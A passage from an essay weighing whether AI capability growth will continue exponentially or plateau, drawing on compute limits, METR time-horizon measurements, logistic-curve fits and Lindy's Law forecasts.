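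- Better chips contribute about 6, if they approach Landauer's limit.
- Making more chips contributes 5 with energy captured on Earth, or 14 with the whole sun.

The software figure is the least reliable, although it makes up about half of the lower total. It is based on counting one operation in a computer as equal to one in a brain, and nobody knows how efficient learning can become. Forethought presents the whole estimate as rough and leaves out regulation and other human constraints that could stop growth earlier.

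Even so, a ceiling 23 orders of magnitude up allows for radical change. It doesn't allow exponential growth for very long. If a quantity doubles every D years and its ceiling is M times the present level, it can grow at that rate for at most

D × log₂ M

years, where log₂ M is the number of doublings that fit below the ceiling. The table applies this to Forethought's two totals.

| Growth in effective compute | 23 orders of magnitude | 32 orders of magnitude |
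|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 23 years | 32 years |
| Doubling every year | 76 years | 106 years |
| 2% a year | 2,700 years | 3,700 years |

If software efficiency and computing power each tripled every year, effective compute would grow almost tenfold a year. At tenfold growth a year, raising the ceiling a billionfold would allow only nine more years of growth.

Progress could therefore be fast over the next decade even if Modis is right that there is a ceiling, and exponential growth could end within a century even if the ceiling is as high as Kurzweil's evidence suggests. Nearer obstacles matter more for a forecast of the next decade. In its later paper on intelligence explosions, Forethought points out that the best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits of physics, and the best possible neural network far below the limits of software. AI could also lack training data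 for some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.

### Whether knowledge or value can keep growing

Perhaps growth could continue in things that don't use up matter. Sandberg thinks it is less obvious that knowledge, culture or value has an upper limit. He notes that the physical limits on storing information are very high and at most rule out storing an infinite amount.

Mathematics contains infinitely many facts to discover, which supports his view. Euclid proved, for example, that there is always another prime number. But the supply of useful facts may still be limited, and most huge primes have no known use.

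People also have to store what they know. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* stresses that information always needs a physical system to carry it, however abstract it seems. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the limits on speed and memory to the whole universe, so even a computer made from all its matter could not exceed them. A civilisation could keep learning forever by forgetting old facts, but limited resources would limit how much it could know at any one time.

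Value is harder to bound because it need not be proportional to the number of bits. A good novel can be worth more than a bad one of the same length. But value may still have a ceiling. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states. If a civilisation also has finitely many possible physical states, and its value at any moment depends only on which one it is in, then one of those states is the best and its value can never go higher.

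One reply is that value can add up over time, so a civilisation that lasts forever could produce unlimited total value without ever improving. That total would grow linearly, though, and the civilisation would need an unlimited supply of energy. Another reply is that people may come to value new things. But to say that value has grown, they would need a scale that covers both the old things and the new, and on any such scale a finite set of states has a maximum value.

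If resources are finite, I think there is a strong case that knowledge held at one time has a limit. Whether value also has a limit depends partly on what people decide to count.

### Different measures of the same progress

The same progress can look very different depending on the measure. If the number of bits in a civilisation's memory grows as the cube of time, the number of possible states of that memory grows faster than exponentially.

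Taking a logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, which still has no ceiling. Forethought's 2026 paper calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. Switching between similar measures changes the apparent speed of growth but not whether it is bounded.

Some measures of the same thing are not similar. Suppose a machine does one task an hour and fails at a fraction p of them. Its reliability is 1 − p, which can't exceed 100%. The average time between failures is 1/p hours, which has no upper limit. Now suppose the failure rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a year:

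| Years left | Reliability | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 1 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 0 | 100% | Infinite |

Reliability rises in a straight line and reaches 100%. The time between failures follows a hyperbola, 100 divided by the number of years left, and becomes infinite on the same day. Forethought compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one. Real machines probably always have some chance of failing, so they may never reach exactly 100%, but nothing dramatic would happen if one did.

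A logistic curve can lose its ceiling in a similar way. If X is the level and K the ceiling, the ratio X/(K − X), which Fisher and Pry plotted for market shares, grows exponentially forever. Whether growth has a ceiling therefore depends on what is being measured and for what purpose. Raising the reliability of an operation from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine failures per thousand patients, and raising it to 99.99% prevents about one more. For a factory that has to run unattended, each of those improvements allows it to run ten times as long.

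### What an infinite time horizon would mean

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which behaves much like the time between failures. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need.

In the simplest case, the model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. If M is its average time between failures, it completes a task of length L with probability

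exp(−L/M)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the probability of success is one half. It equals M ln 2, or about 0.69M, where M is the average time between failures. The 80% horizon is about 0.22M. A model that fails once every ten hours on average would therefore have a 50% horizon of 6.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours. If it never failed, both would be infinite.

Forethought concludes that a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long the tasks were. It could still be worse than people at creative work, learning from a few examples or continuing to learn on the job. Another model might solve much harder problems, or do the same tasks with far less computing power.

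An infinite horizon at a 50% success rate would mean even less. A model that misinterprets the instructions for 30% of tasks, but otherwise makes no mistakes, would complete 70% of tasks of any length, whether an hour or a century. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, but its 80% horizon would be zero because its success rate is below 80% at every length.

A time horizon could therefore become infinite at a finite date while every physical quantity stayed finite. This would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how fast it works. A model that never failed could still take months to design and train its successor.

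## AI progress read as a chain of S-curves

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Some researchers explain this as a chain of S-curves, one for each new way of building AI models. People who accept this explanation disagree about whether the next method will arrive before the current one levels off.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. For years developers improved them mainly by making these training runs bigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model whose training rewarded it for working through a problem in writing and reaching the correct answer. This suggests a chain with two steps, larger pretraining runs and then reasoning training.

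*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, divides the same history differently, using six landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check their code.

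Even the shift to reasoning models could be counted as one step or three. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), let models use more computing power per answer, and had them write out their reasoning.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on the year chosen as the start of the latest S-curve. A forecaster who chooses 2024 will see a young technology with fast growth ahead, while one who chooses 2010 will see a technology whose growth might be nearing its end.

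### Why test scores level off

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. No score can exceed 100%, so any chart of these scores over time must eventually flatten, even if the models keep improving.

A standard formula from educational testing shows how this happens. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

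Suppose ability starts at −4 and rises by 2 units every year. The table gives the scores on an easy test (b = 0) and a hard test (b = 6).

| Year | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 12% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 50% |

Ability rises in a straight line, but the score on each test follows an S-curve. A chart of many tests, each harder than the last, would look like a chain of technologies replacing one another, even though the technology had not changed. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a test is saturated and can no longer show whether their ability is still growing.

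Epoch AI uses a version of this formula to combine many tests into its Capabilities Index. METR's time horizon also avoids the 100% limit, because there is always a longer task, but METR has to find those longer tasks, and its test suite can run out of them.

### What METR has measured

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR has the model attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method and estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes.

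The horizon has grown faster in recent years, though the estimated speed depends on the tasks used. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The last row below is from the 20 November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

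| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Latest trend | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the change between the first two suites came from the tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster than it did on the old tasks.

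By early 2026 the best models were solving most of the tasks, which made their horizons very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In March METR (2026) tried several other reasonable ways to calculate the figure. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to about 7 hours, and correcting for errors in the task lengths as well cut it to between 5 and 6 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later warned that the January tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

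The same proportional rise in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result makes the early part of the trend less impressive.

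### A predicted plateau and the models that followed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that a plateau fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

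METR originally estimated 94 minutes for o3, released just before that date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released just after it. The fitted ceiling is twice the midpoint level, so it must be around 200 minutes.

METR had considered a logistic curve and rejected it, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because tiny differences in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes and squared the errors. With their method, a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error for the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. The midpoint of their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

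Here are the horizons of the last model in their data and some later models. The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from Lee's comparison of it with Opus 4.6, the one for Mythos from Marcus, and the one for GPT-6 Astra from Faisal.

| Model | METR published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | About 6 hours |
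| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

The curve was out of date almost immediately. Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published a figure for Opus 4.5 well above 200 minutes, although its confidence interval included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the paper's date. The new tasks explain some of the gap, but even raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's estimate rose, would put it at only about five hours.

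Ge and colleagues also built a second, more interesting model, in which base ability and reasoning multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

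It needs a separate test because it allowed for several more months of fast growth. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.9 hours, it would have reached about 6.4 hours in early July 2026. Reasoning was then about halfway up its curve, so its contribution could at most roughly double. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, as Ge and colleagues believed, the horizon would level off at no more than about 13 hours.

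GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is about three times that. METR's original exponential was also too low, since the same calculation gives about 10.5 hours for November 2026.

Their paper includes a theorem about what happens when more than two technologies multiply each other. Suppose ability is the product of five identical logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. At first all five grow exponentially, so the total's growth rate is five times that of a single curve. Each curve soon stops contributing to growth after it passes its midpoint, so the total's growth rate falls to four times that initial single-curve rate, then three times, and so on to zero.

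This is correct, but the slowdown happens because the model contains only five curves. If new curves with equally large multiples kept arriving at regular intervals, growth would stay exponential. Ge and colleagues write that progress will plateau unless significant breakthroughs occur, and they leave it to others to judge whether to expect any.

They also presented the plateau as an alternative to continued exponential growth and called both plausible. The version for a 2026 machine-learning conference has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. They could reply that a new breakthrough explains the growth since February. But their model cannot identify a breakthrough beforehand, so that reply would make its forecast of a plateau almost impossible to test.

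### Three waves of AI in a fixed sum

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, looked at a much longer period. They took a yearly count of notable AI systems built since 1950 and fitted it with a sum of three logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

L is the total number of systems by year t, and a₀ is the starting level. Each curve has a gain aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ, where a larger width means slower growth.

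| Wave | Gain (systems) | Midpoint | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 2.3 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 7.3 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 4.3 |

They concluded that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the present wave will plateau between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They define the end of a wave as two standard deviations after its midpoint, where one standard deviation is πw/√3. By this definition, the third wave ends in about 2040, 15.7 years after its midpoint in mid-2024, when the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. A similar fit to the number of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv gives an end date of 2036.

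Any fit of this sum forecasts a limit to growth, because each term approaches its own gain over time and the total approaches a₀ + 15 + 63 + 1,665. A fourth curve would raise that ceiling, but the formula doesn't include one because a wave that hasn't started has no data to fit. A single curve fitted in 1970 would have forecast a permanent plateau after about the first 15 systems.

The fitted gains suggest a different forecast. The second wave was about four times as large as the first, and the third was 26 times as large as the second. Three waves are far too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign that the chain is ending. Jin and colleagues expect breakthroughs before the third wave is over, as happened with the previous two.

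Their date for the midpoint is also weak. The data end in 2023, a year before the fitted midpoint, and early fits tend to place the midpoint too close to the present, so the date may be a result of that bias.

A bigger problem is that Jin and colleagues counted AI systems and papers instead of measuring what AI can do. GPT-4 and a much weaker program from the 1960s each add one to the count of systems. The number of papers depends on how many researchers there are and how often they publish. Jin and colleagues also fitted curves to the number of internet users, as a stand-in for the supply of training data, and to the number of transistors per graphics chip, as a stand-in for computing power. Both curves approach their ceilings after 2035. The number of internet users has to level off because the population is limited, but people can keep producing new text after everyone is online.

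### One jump or a lasting acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared forecasting curves by how well they predicted later data, which is a much better test than how closely they fit data the forecaster has already seen. It used four measures of AI ability: Epoch's own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early data, checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

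Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, the best forecasts overall came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, including some without a jump, so the data don't show exactly how growth changed.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

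The eight curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola, and none levels off. The comparison could therefore reveal an acceleration, but it could not show that an S-curve fit best. Adding a logistic curve would have made it more useful for the dispute with Ge and colleagues.

The Capabilities Index has continued to rise since then. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate five points is about four months of progress. The index behaves much like a chess rating, and a steady rise of 14 points a year can accompany exponential growth in the time horizon.

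Some of this year's acceleration may come from a single large jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the results of Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't keep repeating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, accepts that the public models alone could support this reading, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR included those models and estimated that Anthropic's progress on the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). The public can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

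Reasoning training could also produce a temporary acceleration lasting several years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. Suppose a company triples its total computing every year but increases the part used for reinforcement learning tenfold. If that part starts at 1% of the total, it reaches 37% after three years. It can't grow tenfold again without exceeding the whole budget, so after that it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

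The November data show no such slowdown, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year. The prediction also covers 2027, so it could still come true.

Growth on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

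In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies show shorter horizons and slower growth than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports the claim about shorter horizons. In October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was a few hours at most, far below the working week on METR's tests.

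OpenAI's figures give less support to the claim that growth has slowed. In March, agents completed 23% of the tasks that take two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of the tasks that take four to eight hours, so the horizon at this level of success more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate and covers only June to October. Progress on highly reliable work may well be slower, but these figures don't show a plateau.

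### A default for trends nobody understands

Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Without that understanding, he falls back on Lindy's Law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so he expects the trend to last about another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

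The 22% follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend has lasted t years, it will last at least x more only if that fraction is no greater than t/(t + x). The chance of this is

P(at least x more years) = t/(t + x)

With t = 7 and x = 2, the trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of continuing for two more years and a 22% chance of ending before then. Its chance of lasting another seven years is 7/14, or 50%. Seven more years is therefore the median, although Alexander says the trend will last that long "on average". The mean is infinite because the formula gives a small chance to extremely long trends.

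The result depends on when the trend started, and AI has several possible starting dates.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, the first GPT model by Alexander's dating | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the start of the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 | 50% |

Alexander writes that the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed shape, which happened when reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's analysis. His own rule then gives even odds that the present fast growth will end within two years, though growth could return to the slower exponential of 2019 to 2024 rather than plateau.

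The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People pay most attention to a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. If everyone first noticed S-curves near their midpoints, Lindy's Law would predict too much further growth.

A third problem is that we know something about the resources AI progress uses up. If spending must double every year to keep the trend going, it will be 128 times higher after seven more years. For Alphabet alone, that increase would turn its planned 2026 investment into $26 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of annual world output. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could reduce the bill, but a forecaster who has studied these costs shouldn't make the same forecast as one who knows only that the trend is seven years old.

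Alexander would probably agree, since he proposes the rule only for people who treat AI as a black box. He mainly demands that anyone who predicts an early plateau either model the causes or explain why Lindy's Law doesn't apply. This demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to anyone who predicts the trend will continue for decades.

### How soon the next method might arrive

Some critics think that language models will never match human intelligence and that AI needs a new approach. Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing one wouldn't necessarily cause a long delay. By Lindy's Law, the median wait for another advance as big as an earlier one equals the time since the earlier one. That is nine years for the transformer and sixteen for modern deep learning.

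An early arrival is more likely than one might expect. Setting t/(t + x) to 75% gives x = t/3, so there is a 25% chance of an advance comparable to the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one comparable to deep learning within about five.

These figures are a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that a new approach is decades away, but they are weak evidence about when it will arrive. The rule would have done badly on one case in Alexander's list. In 2009, 42 years after the 1967 landmark, it would have given only a 2% chance of another within a year, and deep learning arrived in 2010. One case can't refute a rule about probabilities, but the list also depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2017 could be sure that the transformer would matter more than other inventions of the time.

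New methods might also get harder to find. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI systems may soon add to the number of researchers. The time stays constant only if research grows as fast as the effort each new advance requires. Nobody has measured that effort for inventions as large as the transformer, so the claim about constant intervals is a guess.

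His stronger argument is that a new method could spread quickly. The first commercially successful transformer product, ChatGPT, came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models. They now have the computers to try a promising method at full scale almost at once. That could shorten the slow early part of the next S-curve considerably.

Alexander also expects companies to have alternatives ready. While larger language models keep bringing improvements, companies have little reason to risk money on anything else. If those improvements stopped, he thinks companies would spend a few confused months trying the available alternatives, and then progress would resume. This resembles Kurzweil's argument that pressure builds for a successor, and it has the same weakness, since the companies' search might go no better than the particle physicists' did.
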